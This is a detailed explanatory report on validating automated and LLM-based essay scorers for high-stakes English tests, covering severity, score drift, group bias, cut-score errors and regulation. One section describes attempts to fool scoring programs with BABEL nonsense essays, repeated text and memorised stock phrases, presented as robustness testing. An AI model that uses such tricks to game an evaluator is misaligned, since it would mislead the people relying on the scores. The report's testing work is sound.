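All five rows use measures that can hide severity or leniency. LanguageCert's averages rule out serious severity or leniency on its test. Pearson's white paper and the scorer evaluation in Duolingo's manual give only correlations, so readers can't check for either problem.

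None of the providers' documents above includes exact match, MAE, R² or the result of a constant guess. Developers of practice tools publish these figures more often, even when the results are poor. The providers have a partial excuse for omitting exact match, because their programs produce fine-grained scores, which the providers later combine and convert to another scale. That excuse doesn't apply to MAE or R².

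Results near the usual cut scores would be the most useful addition. A university that requires 120 on the Duolingo test, or a visa office that requires a particular PTE score, wants to know how often the program and a panel of examiners would disagree about whether a candidate reached that score. A correlation over the whole scale doesn't show this, because much of its strength comes from distinguishing very weak writers from very strong ones.

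Pearson could quickly publish data from its human rescores, each of which gives a second result for an exam that a program had mostly marked. It tells teachers that the two results are close in most cases, with noticeable differences in "rare cases", but gives no numbers. People who ask for a rescore aren't typical candidates. Many are probably just below a score they need, which would make the data more relevant to a university interested in borderline decisions.

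### How far to take a provider's word

There are good reasons to take these studies seriously. Thousands of candidates took part, and trained raters marked their work under supervision. The programs were trained on answers to the same test, so they don't mark too harshly, as a chatbot may when simply asked for a band. Providers can also catch strange answers before they cause problems, and a Writing score based on several tasks depends less on any one error. The correlations of 0.85 to 0.88 are well above the practice website's 0.60, and the difference is unlikely to come only from how the results are presented.

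Each provider chose its own data, measures and pass mark, which is a reason not to rely on its report alone. LanguageCert set three targets and met them all. One was a discrepancy rate below 10%, but LanguageCert hasn't published the threshold it used to define a discrepancy. A provider could also choose not to publish poor results. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because they don't have the scripts or the scoring programs. Pearson states that no third party has access to its scoring algorithms.

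Criticism from competitors needs the same caution. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, compares TOEFL with the Duolingo test and argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated scoring limits what its test can measure. The report was published by ETS, which makes TOEFL, and TOEFL now also relies on automated scoring.

*AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026) reports that speakers at a Pearson event for university admissions staff in November 2026 said universities should ask why a test uses AI and expect openness about how it works. Providers could be much more open by publishing a table of program scores against examiner scores for a random sample of scripts with two independent human marks. Anyone could use the table to calculate every figure discussed so far, while competitors would learn almost nothing from it about how the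 program works.

Other exam bodies have gone further. ACT, which runs an American university admissions test, uses a program for one of the two scores on each essay. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes the program, but it is ACT's own report. New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, paid an outside research organisation to review the program that marks its national writing assessment. The review (NZCER, 2026) covered two rounds of the exam and recommended changes. NZQA says it confirmed that the approach was fit for purpose and found no substantial differences in human–program agreement by gender, ethnicity or social background.

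## Severity, compression and group differences behind good agreement figures

The correlations that test providers publish can't reveal a scorer's severity. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 study by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, measured how large this error can be in language models. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to select striking results afterwards.

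Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays by American school students. None of the essays comes from an English proficiency test, so the error sizes may not carry over to IELTS or TOEFL.

### Similar correlations, very different scores

On the Portuguese essays, all 12 correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. The average errors ran from 30 points too high to 189 points too low, a range of 219 points. Here are five of the models, with R² calculated from a human standard deviation of about 180 points, which the paper's figures imply:

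| Model | Correlation | Average error | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 216 | −0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 | −0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −40 | 165 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 | −0.03 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 | 216 | −0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick have the same correlation, but their average scores for the same essays are 149 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of the 12 models and still does much worse than giving every essay the average score. Seven of the 12 have a negative R² (own calculation).

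Two trained people marked each American essay, so Sunkavalli could compare the models with human markers. The two humans' averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range on any of the four sets of essays. The models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the range, and all 11 models averaged below the humans on every set. Even after allowing for the wider spread expected from 11 markers than from two, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the humans.

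The check for severity is the average error, which any developer who has calculated a correlation can work out from the same scores.

### Asking the same model again

Some developers ask a model to score each essay several times and average the results. Sunkavalli tested this by collecting at least three scores per essay from every model. For nine of the models, a single score had a reliability of 0.80 or more, meaning that a repeat would give nearly the same ranking. The other three needed two scores to reach that level.

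But averaging only cancels the random variation between attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an RMSE of 243 points when its three scores for each essay were averaged, and an unlimited number of attempts would lower that only to about 242. Removing the model's average error of 189 points would cut the RMSE to 153 (own calculation).

A developer has to compare the averaged score with a human mark to find out whether repeated scoring helps, because comparing the repeated scores with each other measures only their stability.

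### Recalibrating with human-scored essays

The simplest correction for severity is to measure the program's average error on a small human-scored sample and subtract it from every later score. Sunkavalli tried this and two more elaborate corrections, and tested each on 400 other essays. The figures are averages over the 12 models.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
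| Subtract the average error | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average error | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average error | 100 | 160 |
| Linear correction | 100 | 154 |
| Match the human score distribution | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays give most of the improvement on average, but any one sample of ten can mislead. If a program's errors have a standard deviation of 160 points, the estimated correction has a standard error of about 51 points with 10 essays, 29 with 30 and 16 with 100 (own calculation). A sample of 30 to 100 essays is a sensible compromise between cost and precision.

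The last method, equipercentile equating, gives the program's top 10% of essays the scores that humans gave their own top 10%, and so on down the scale. Sunkavalli attributes its poor result to overfitting. A simpler explanation is that it stretches the program's scores to the full human spread, which increases squared error when the program ranks essays only moderately well. At the models' average correlation of about 0.52, this stretching would produce an RMSE of about 177 even with unlimited data, while the best straight-line fit would give 154 (own calculation). Both figures nearly match Sunkavalli's results, so an RMSE of 154 is close to the lowest these models can reach.

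A correction also applies only to the conditions in which the developer measured it. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five, the models' severity shifted by up to 0.79 human standard deviations. Rewording the English instructions changed which models were strictest. The developer should finish the prompt before measuring the correction, and should measure it on human-scored essays from the same test.

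### When the supplier changes the model

A practice tool that uses a commercial language model can change without its developer touching it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
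| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A fall of 133 points is 0.74 of the human standard deviation. On a test where writing scores have a standard deviation of one band, a shift of that size would lower every learner's score by about three-quarters of a band. The correlation would not have revealed the drop, since it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

Sunkavalli had expected QWK to stay flat as well, but it changed clearly in four of the five comparisons. It fell from 0.36 to 0.25 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. QWK can therefore indicate that scoring has changed, but it doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

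A better check is to keep a fixed set of essays, store the old version's scores and have the new version score the same essays. The differences between essays then cancel out. With 20 essays, this check would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift would need about 100 essays. The check requires no new human marking, though correcting a change does.

Storing the scores in advance is important because the old version may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli between the Portuguese and English parts of the study.

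### When compression is partly an illusion

The models also seemed to compress the ENEM scale. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect scorer, because of regression to the mean. The essays with the highest human marks include some that deserved them and some that had a generous marker. A second mark on those essays will tend to be lower, and a second mark on the lowest-marked essays will tend to be higher.

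Two human marks per essay solve the problem, because the tester can sort the essays by the first marker's score and measure the program against the second marker's, whose errors didn't affect the sorting. When Sunkavalli did this with the American essays, all 11 models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets. The third set showed no compression, and the pattern was reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. Compression is common enough to test for, but a developer shouldn't assume it.

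The same caution applies to Gayed's TOEFL study, in which the fine-tuned model had a QWK of 0.702 and almost never missed by more than one level. The model rated 42.3% of the low essays and 27.0% of the high ones as medium, which looks like strong compression.

ETS's own raters might have done much the same. If scores follow a normal curve and the average of two ratings had a reliability of 0.82, as the 2006–07 TOEFL figures imply, a second pair of raters would have moved about 41% of the low essays up to medium and 26% of the high ones down (own calculation). The model compresses the scale somewhat, since it put 60.1% of all essays in the medium level, compared with ETS's 54.3%. But most of its apparent overscoring of weak writers could come from uncertainty in the human scores.

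Better human scores can change how accurate an automated scorer appears. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of scorer on the TCF, a French exam taken for purposes such as citizenship and immigration. They used 27,683 essays with two raters each and 961 more with 9 to 55 raters each. On the larger set, their best scorer put about 56% of essays at C2, the top level, into C1. Its results at C2 improved sharply on the essays with more raters. Wilkens and colleagues suspect that humans find C2 hard to judge consistently, partly because its official descriptions are vague.

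### Too harsh on grammar

A program can have a small error on the overall score and a large one on a single criterion. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, by Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, looked at this in the ELLIPSE essays by English learners, where human raters scored six aspects of writing from 1 to 5. The best of the five models tested, Llama 3.1 70B, made these average errors when the prompt simply listed the aspects:

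| Aspect | Average error | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 |
| Conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) | −1.05 | 0.22 |

The average error of 1.04 is very large, given that the human grammar scores had a standard deviation of only 0.69. It implies an R² of about −2.1, which would rise to about 0.2 if the developer shifted the model's scores to match the human average (own calculation). Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model's scores depend mainly on formal correctness, while human raters are more forgiving if the meaning is clear.

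Giving the model full descriptions of each score level didn't solve the problem. The error on grammar shrank slightly to −0.95, but the error on cohesion grew from −0.12 to −0.55. Detailed instructions worked better when the model gave a single overall score to American school essays.

Kucia and colleagues used the bootstrap to find out how many human-scored essays a developer needs to detect such a bias. They started with five essays, drew 10,000 random samples of five from them, allowing repeats, and calculated the average error in each. If the middle 95% of those averages were all above or all below zero, they counted the bias as detected. Otherwise they added five essays and tried again.

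Five essays were enough for most combinations of model, prompt and aspect on ELLIPSE. One combination on the American school essays needed 1,460 because the model's average error there was close to zero.

Five essays can be enough to show that a model is too harsh, but they are too few to determine how much to add to its scores. The errors in the grammar scores had a standard deviation of about 0.63, so five essays would leave a margin of roughly half a point or more either way. Thirty essays would narrow it to about 0.2 and 100 to about 0.12 (own calculation). Testing again after every five essays also makes a false alarm more likely. A developer should choose the sample size in advance and calculate the average error for each criterion separately.

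Asking for all the criteria at once can also cause a halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression influences every score. Sunkavalli estimated this effect from the correlation between a model's scores for different criteria, after allowing for essay quality. Scoring each criterion in a separate request cut that correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. It's still unclear whether models show a stronger halo effect than trained humans, but separate requests would help a learner who wants to know whether to work on grammar or organisation.

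### TOEFL scores by first language

A scorer can have an average error of zero across all candidates and still favour one group over another. Gayed's TOEFL essays are well suited to testing this because they include 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. The table shows seven of those languages. The offset is how far, on average, the program scores a group's essays above or below all essays at the same ETS level, in standard deviations of its scores at that level.

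| First language | Exact match, all essays | Exact match, medium essays | Exact match, high essays | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 75.9% | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 77.5% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Chinese | 78.5% | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 76.1% | 89.8% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 79.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |

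Overall exact match differs by less than five percentage points across all 11 languages. It is slightly higher for Japanese speakers than for German speakers. The program rated nearly half of the Japanese speakers' high-level essays too low, but made up for this by rating more of their medium-level essays correctly. A developer who compared only the overall figures would conclude that the program treats the groups alike.

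How often the model saw each language in training doesn't fully explain the pattern, because its 480 training essays included similar numbers by Korean and Spanish speakers, whose scores are offset in opposite directions. Gayed also points to a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was most lenient towards German speakers among the four groups tested.

But the offsets don't prove that the program is unfair. ETS placed 61.2% of the German essays in the high level, compared with 17.1% of the Japanese ones, so German essays may also be better on average than Japanese essays in the same level. Gayed acknowledges that the three levels are too coarse to rule this out.

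At the medium level, the program scored essays by speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) 0.33 points higher, on its scale of 0 to 5, than essays by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers. By a rough estimate, a perfect scorer would still show a gap of about 0.16 points there, assuming that quality follows a normal curve in each group and that two averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.82. Real differences in quality could also explain most of the 0.30-point gap at the high level, but no more than about half of the 0.21-point gap at the low level (own calculation). The program probably does favour the European group, but by less than the raw gaps.

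A conclusive test would compare essays with the same detailed human score, or have new raters mark a sample without knowing the writers' first languages. ETS has the original scores, so it could run the first test.

### Other evidence on groups

Compression can also look like group bias. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described an ETS test in which GPT-4o scored 13,121 American school essays on a scale of 1 to 6. The model's average was 2.8 and the human raters' was 3.7, and the model marked essays by Asian American students down by about another quarter of a point.

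Human raters had given Asian American students an average of 4.3, well above the rest. A program that shrinks score differences between essays to 58% of their size would lower the average of any group 0.6 points above the overall mean by an extra quarter-point (own calculation). The models in Rangel and Davalos's study compressed scores by about that much. Comparing Asian American students' essays with other essays that received the same human score would show whether there is any difference that compression doesn't explain.

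Removing names from essays doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* used more than 25,000 argumentative essays and found that GPT-4o could partly infer students' backgrounds from the writing alone. Even without information about the writer, a program can react to writing habits that are more common in one group.

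Test companies have long known about the risk of group differences. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, looked for differences by gender, ethnicity and country. Results from that period may not apply to today's programs and tests.

The French certification study is more reassuring. Wilkens and colleagues checked for differences by gender, task and the language candidates use most in daily life. For each group, they compared the size of the program's errors, its average error, and its average error among candidates of equal ability. They found no bias in the full set of essays or in the set with many raters. They found small effects of language and task only on the 791 essays where two raters disagreed by two levels, and only in some models.

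Several things may explain the difference from Gayed's results. The French researchers trained their programs on more than 20,000 essays from the exam itself, sampled to balance the main languages, while Gayed's model was trained on 480. They also had detailed levels and, for some essays, much better human scores. One of them works for France Éducation international, which runs the exam and helped fund the research.

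Group averages can't reveal every unfair result, and some can be found only by reading the worst errors one by one. Wilkens and colleagues also read essays that the program had scored badly wrong. Human raters put one at B1 for its fluency and sentence structure, but the program put it at A1 because of its many misspellings, such as "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag). Another candidate had typed "è" instead of "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard or eyesight problem. A French reader could easily understand the text, but the program misscored it.

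### Essays written to fool the program

All the essays so far came from people trying to write well. A candidate who knows how a program works may try something else.

Test developers took this seriously early on. A bibliography from the US National Council of Teachers of English lists a 2001 study, *Stumping e-rater*, which invited writing specialists, linguists and software experts to submit essays that would challenge the ETS scoring program.

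The best-known critic of automated essay scoring was Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT. In 2014, he and students from MIT and Harvard built the BABEL Generator, a program that produces nonsense essays. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they meant it to show that an incoherent essay can score highly if it has enough of the features that scoring programs measure. Several scoring programs gave BABEL essays high marks.

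ETS researchers reported in 2018 that e-rater could flag BABEL essays. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman replied that this solved a problem that didn't exist, since no student could use the generator in an exam. His objection is fair, because the filter may not recognise padding that a person has memorised. But it also limits what BABEL proves. The generator exposed a weakness in the scoring programs, but we can't tell from it how often candidates exploited that weakness. The memorised templates in PTE Academic are better evidence that some candidates try to do so.

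Padding seems less likely to inflate scores given by language models. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered 545 short answers and rescored them with a system built on GPT-5 models. The answers came from a test of skills such as teamwork, averaged 54 words and had scores from 1 to 5.

| Change to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
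| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| The whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A summary of the question's scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Repeating the answer lowered the score by 0.29 points. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, the same trick raised scores from an older transformer-based scorer by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The GPT-5 system also gave much lower scores to answers written for a different question. The stock phrase was the only addition that raised the score, by 0.17 points. Candidates could memorise several such phrases, but the study didn't test combining them.

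Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which developed the system. The test doesn't measure English, and the system's scores hardly changed when random errors affected up to 30% of the letters in an answer. That is a strength in a test of teamwork, but it would be a serious fault in an English exam, where spelling should count towards the score.

A program that doesn't reward padding can still misjudge an essay's content. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) found that existing scoring programs and language models often gave harmful essays higher scores than ordinary argumentative ones.

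Any developer can copy Walsh and Ivan's method, which is to take essays with known scores, repeat paragraphs, insert memorised phrases or attach the essay to the wrong question, and score them again. For an IELTS tool, the altered set should also include essays with added spelling and grammar mistakes, whose scores ought to fall. This check covers only the tricks the developer thinks of. France Éducation international uses its scoring program alongside human raters, who can spot off-topic answers that the program misses.

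## From scoring error to wrong results, and the decision to use a scorer

Universities and visa offices rarely ask about a scorer's MAE or R². They compare one candidate's band with a cut score.

Suppose a course requires 6.5 in Writing and a candidate's true score is exactly 6.5. An unbiased scorer marks one essay, and its errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 bands, about the same as DeepSeek's in Sangia's test of free chatbots. A score of 6.25 or above rounds to 6.5 or higher, so the candidate fails only when the error is below −0.25, which happens 36% of the time.

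The full writing band also includes Task 1, at half the weight. If the scorer's errors on the two tasks are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the band has a standard deviation of:

0.7 × √(1² + 2²) ÷ 3 = 0.52

The candidate's chance of failing drops only to 32%. The next table (own calculation) shows how likely candidates who deserve different bands are to get a reported band of 6.5 or higher. The last two columns use the same scorers, but with every score half a band too low.

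| Deserved band | One essay | Two tasks | One essay, severe scorer | Two tasks, severe scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 14% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 6.0 | 36% | 32% | 14% | 8% |
| 6.5 | 64% | 68% | 36% | 32% |
| 7.0 | 86% | 92% | 64% | 68% |
| 7.5 | 96% | 99% | 86% | 92% |

A scorer that is half a band too severe gives every candidate the chances of someone who deserves half a band less. A second task doesn't help, and it makes things slightly worse for the candidate who deserves 6.5, because averaging brings the result closer to the 6.0 that the scorer gives this person on average.

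The gain from a second task is also smaller if the errors aren't independent. The same program scores both tasks and may react to the same habit in each, such as frequent misspellings of easy words. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, their combined standard deviation is 0.62 instead of 0.52 (own calculation).

Human examiners make borderline mistakes too. IELTS's reported reliability of 0.92 implies an error of 0.28 bands, and at that level of error 19% of candidates who deserve exactly 6.5 would get 6.0 or less (own calculation). A downward error of half a band would put a candidate at the cut score below it, even though an average error of that size looks small on a scale from 0 to 9.

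### A minimum for each skill or for the average

A half-band error in Writing moves the average of the four IELTS sections by 0.125. That average is always a multiple of 0.125, and four different averages round to each overall band. For example, 6.25, 6.375, 6.5 and 6.625 all become 6.5. If the four averages are equally common, losing half a band in Writing lowers the overall band of one candidate in four. Where Writing has a separate minimum, as it does for the UK's Skilled Worker visa, all candidates who were exactly on the minimum fail if they lose half a band.

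Meeting several minimums at once is harder still. A candidate who deserves exactly 6.5 in all four sections, each scored with an independent random error of 0.52 bands, has about an 88% chance of an overall 6.5 but only a 22% chance of getting at least 6.5 in every section (own calculation). Universities have good reasons to set a minimum for each skill, since a strong reader may still be unable to write a report. But those that do need more accurate scores for each skill than those that look only at the average.

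### Classification accuracy and consistency

Test researchers use two percentages to summarise how often results are wrong. Classification accuracy is the share of candidates whose reported score puts them on the same side of the cut as the score they deserve. Classification consistency is the share who would stay on the same side if the test measured them again independently. Researchers need an estimate of the deserved scores to calculate accuracy, but only two sets of results to calculate consistency.

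The following figures (own calculation) assume that deserved scores have a standard deviation of one band and that half the candidates deserve to pass.

| Standard deviation of errors | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (program, one essay) | 81% | 73% |
| 0.52 (program, two tasks) | 85% | 79% |
| 0.28 (examiner, from IELTS's 0.92) | 91% | 88% |

Consistency is lower than accuracy here because both measurements contain errors. A program can also get a misleading 100% for consistency if the tester runs it twice on the same essays, so the second result has to come from another essay or an independent marker.

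Pass/fail accuracy, like the other percentages, should be compared with the accuracy of a constant guess. If the same candidates faced a cut score of 5.5, about 84% would deserve to pass. Passing everyone would then be about 84% accurate, and the program with an error of 0.52 would reach only 90% (own calculation).

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the scorer makes. At the cut score where half the candidates deserve to pass, the unbiased program wrongly fails about 8% of all candidates and wrongly passes another 8%. If the program is half a band too severe, wrong fails rise to 19% and wrong passes fall to 2%. Accuracy drops only from 85% to 79%, but more than a third of deserving candidates now fail (own calculation). Providers should therefore publish the wrong-fail and wrong-pass rates separately. *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli's study of 12 language models,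 reports a worst wrong-fail rate of 56% at a cut score, which fell to 10% after the models were calibrated on human-scored essays.

How much the automated score counts toward the final result also matters. Casabianca and colleagues (2023) used results from 11,532 students on an American school test of English that sorts students into four levels. They replaced the human score on one picture-description question with the program's score and checked who changed level. Although the question supplied less than 5% of the points and the program scored it extremely accurately, 0.7% of students changed level. When the researchers shortened the test so that the question supplied almost 9% of the points, 1.2% changed level.

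They then added random noise to the program's scores until the correlation with the true scores fell from 0.99 to 0.68. On the short test, about 1,150 students (10%) changed level. A Task 2 essay counts for two thirds of the IELTS writing band, so an error there affects the result far more than an error on the picture question.

### What re-marks can show

A second marking is the most direct evidence of how often the first one produced a wrong result, but re-mark statistics are easy to misread. Of the candidates in the table above who receive 6.0 and need 6.5, about 29% would get 6.5 or more if a second examiner re-marked their work and both examiners had an error of 0.28 bands. With errors of 0.52 bands, 39% would (own calculation). Random error alone would produce these gains, without any bias in the first marking.

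Candidates who ask for a re-mark are also a selected group, so a high success rate among them doesn't mean the same share of all candidates got the wrong mark. The fairest way to estimate that share is to have examiners re-mark a random sample without seeing the first mark.

IELTS's 0.92 comes from flagged scripts, and Pearson discusses its rescores only in general terms, so neither provides that estimate. There is therefore no good public comparison of how often examiners overturn a program's results at a cut score and how often they overturn each other's.

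### What the scorer will do, and how well people do it

The decision to approve a scorer should start with the scorer's role. Joanna Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, argues that the evidence required rises with the stakes of the test and with the program's influence on the result. A program that is the sole marker needs more evidence than one that checks examiners' marking.

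She also distinguishes between programs meant to predict examiners' marks, to complement them, to replicate them with their flaws, and to improve on them. The aim affects what counts as proof. Close agreement with examiners supports a claim that a program predicts their marks, but it can't show that the program marks better than they do, because a program that corrected their mistakes would agree with them less.

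The next step is to measure how well people mark. Two examiners independently mark the same random sample, and the tester compares the program with each of them. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, likewise consider the purpose of the program, the design of the test and the quality of the human scores when deciding whether a scorer is ready for use. A program may look good because the examiners it is compared with mark poorly, in which case the provider should improve the human marking first.

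Agreement is only one of five kinds of evidence in the framework that ETS researchers published in 2012. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, also ask:

- whether what the program can score fits the purpose of the test
- how its scores relate to independent measures, which could include the candidate's reading score or later university grades
- whether it works as well on other tasks and versions of the test
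- what its use does to the candidates as a whole and to groups among them.

The independent measures are useful because they don't share the examiners' errors. If a program agrees with examiners but predicts later writing grades less accurately than they do, it has probably learned some of their scoring habits but not the judgement behind them.

### The thresholds of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.15

Many testing programmes turn the agreement part of that framework into three pass marks:

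- QWK or the correlation between program and human scores is at least 0.70.
- That figure is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The program's average differs from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations (the standardised mean difference).

Each rule catches a problem the others can miss. The first sets a minimum, so a program can't qualify merely by matching examiners who barely agree. The second raises the requirement when examiners are consistent. If two of them agree at 0.87, the program needs more than 0.77. The third rules out programs that mark too harshly, a fault that correlation doesn't measure. ChatGPT in Sangia's test would probably pass the first rule, with an estimated correlation of 0.77, but its average score was about 0.8 standard deviations too low.

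The usual reason for requiring a correlation of 0.70 is that the program then accounts for about half the variance in human scores, but this is true only after an ideal correction of its average and spread. Without this correction, a program with a correlation of 0.70, the same spread as the examiners and a severity of 0.15 has an R² of 0.38 (own calculation). It is also unclear from this reasoning why half should be enough. Less could be enough for a test that places students in a free language class, and more may be needed for one that decides a visa.

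A program that only just passes all three rules can still do badly at a cut score. If two examiners' scores correlate at 0.80, and human scores average 6.5 with a standard deviation of one band, one examiner would wrongly fail 29% of the candidates who deserve exactly 6.5. The program would fail 44% of them on one essay, and about nine percentage points of that come from the severity the rules permit (own calculation).

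The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* criticizes agreement thresholds in general, because agreement statistics can't establish how much error a set of scores contains or what kind it is. As a test includes more written questions, scores that meet the usual thresholds may contain more total error than the test's owners would accept.

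PRMSE, an alternative to QWK, estimates accuracy against true scores, but Casabianca and colleagues found no single safe value for it in the 2023 study. They added different kinds of error to the program's scores on the picture question and recalibrated the test each time. On the short test, making the scores too widely spread lowered PRMSE to 0.68, and 1.3% of students changed level. Making the scores too generous lowered it to 0.66, and 7.8% changed level. The difference probably depends on how many students are near a level boundary and which way the error moves their scores.

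The framework's most important limitation is that Williamson and colleagues wrote its high-stakes guidelines for programs that complement human marking. In that arrangement the human score dilutes the program's error, so a provider that removes the human score can't rely on the same thresholds. The thresholds are still a sensible first filter. A scorer that misses them shouldn't mark a high-stakes test, but one that meets them still needs further checks.

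### Groups and cut scores

Even small differences in how a scorer treats two groups matter at the cut. Suppose it marks one group 0.2 bands too high and another of equal size 0.2 bands too low. With a random error of 0.52 bands, it would wrongly fail 19% of the candidates who deserve exactly 6.5 in the first group and 46% in the second (own calculation).

The provider should therefore compare candidates who deserve the same band, and report false fails and false passes by first language, gender and disability. It should do this at every commonly used cut score, because a scorer that pulls scores toward the middle of the scale can be accurate around 6.0 and still wrongly fail candidates who need 7.5.

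These checks take more marking than a correlation does. To estimate a false-fail rate of around 30% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 320 scripts that deserve the band at the cut (own calculation), and another 320 or so for each group. Several examiners have to mark each script, because a single examiner would put some scripts on the wrong side of the cut.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), another group of ETS researchers, say that programs built on generative models need further evidence, partly because it is hard to see how such a model reaches a score and its scores may be inconsistent. An expert can inspect every weight in a regression on measured features and confirm that the same essay always gets the same score, but the provider of a prompted model has to test how much irrelevant features affect the score and how stable it is.

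### Trial, monitoring and appeals

Before the program's scores count, it can mark live scripts in the background while examiners decide the results. This trial shows how the program handles real questions, blank answers and memorised essays, which a cleaned benchmark may leave out. Before the trial, the provider should fix the exact version of the program and the thresholds it must meet. If the provider adjusts the program after seeing the results, it needs new scripts for the final test.

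Approval then has to be conditional on monitoring. Rescoring a fixed set of essays can detect a change in the program, as Sunkavalli showed, but not a change in how candidates write, such as a new template that spreads through coaching schools. To detect that, examiners have to keep marking a random sample of new scripts. If the difference between program and examiner has a standard deviation of 0.8 bands, a sample of about 500 scripts would detect a shift of 0.1 bands in the average difference four times out of five, and about 125 would detect a shift of 0.2 bands equally often (own calculation).

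*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of continuing maintenance to human raters as well as to programs. Monitoring a program doesn't work if the examiners who check it have become stricter.

An appeal needs a fresh human judgement. Running the same program again will return the same score or, with some language models, a slightly different one for no good reason. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) adds that the explanation for an AI mark may be unreliable or missing, which makes the mark hard to challenge. A language model can always write a justification, but that text may not describe what produced the score. The appeal examiner should therefore assess the essay against the band descriptors without seeing the program's score or explanation.

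The rule for which mark counts after an appeal also affects errors. If candidates keep the better of the two marks, appeals correct some wrong fails but add wrong passes. If the new mark replaces the old one even when it is lower, as with PTE Academic, fewer people with a weak case will appeal, but some cautious people with a good case won't appeal either. Averaging the two marks is usually more accurate than either rule, unless the first mark was plainly mistaken.

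### What regulators allow

Ofqual has the clearest position. In the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels, a program alone can't determine a student's mark. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* attributes this rule to the definition of an assessor as "a person" who marks or reviews marking, so greater accuracy wouldn't make a program eligible.

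Ofqual also objects that AI is "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, citing the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It does support using AI to check examiners' work and train new examiners. Joanna Williamson also accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking under the right conditions, and thinks it may be more viable where a test repeats similar tasks with similar candidates. English proficiency tests fit that description fairly well. Ofqual's rules apply to such a test only if the provider offers it as a regulated qualification in England.

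Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classifies AI that evaluates learning outcomes or determines admission to educational institutions as high-risk. This probably covers a scorer for a university admissions test, but it's less clear whether it covers one for a test that someone takes only to get a job. The Act allows high-risk systems, but their providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum QWK or maximum rate of wrong fails, so a provider could presumably choose a metric that makes its scorer look better.

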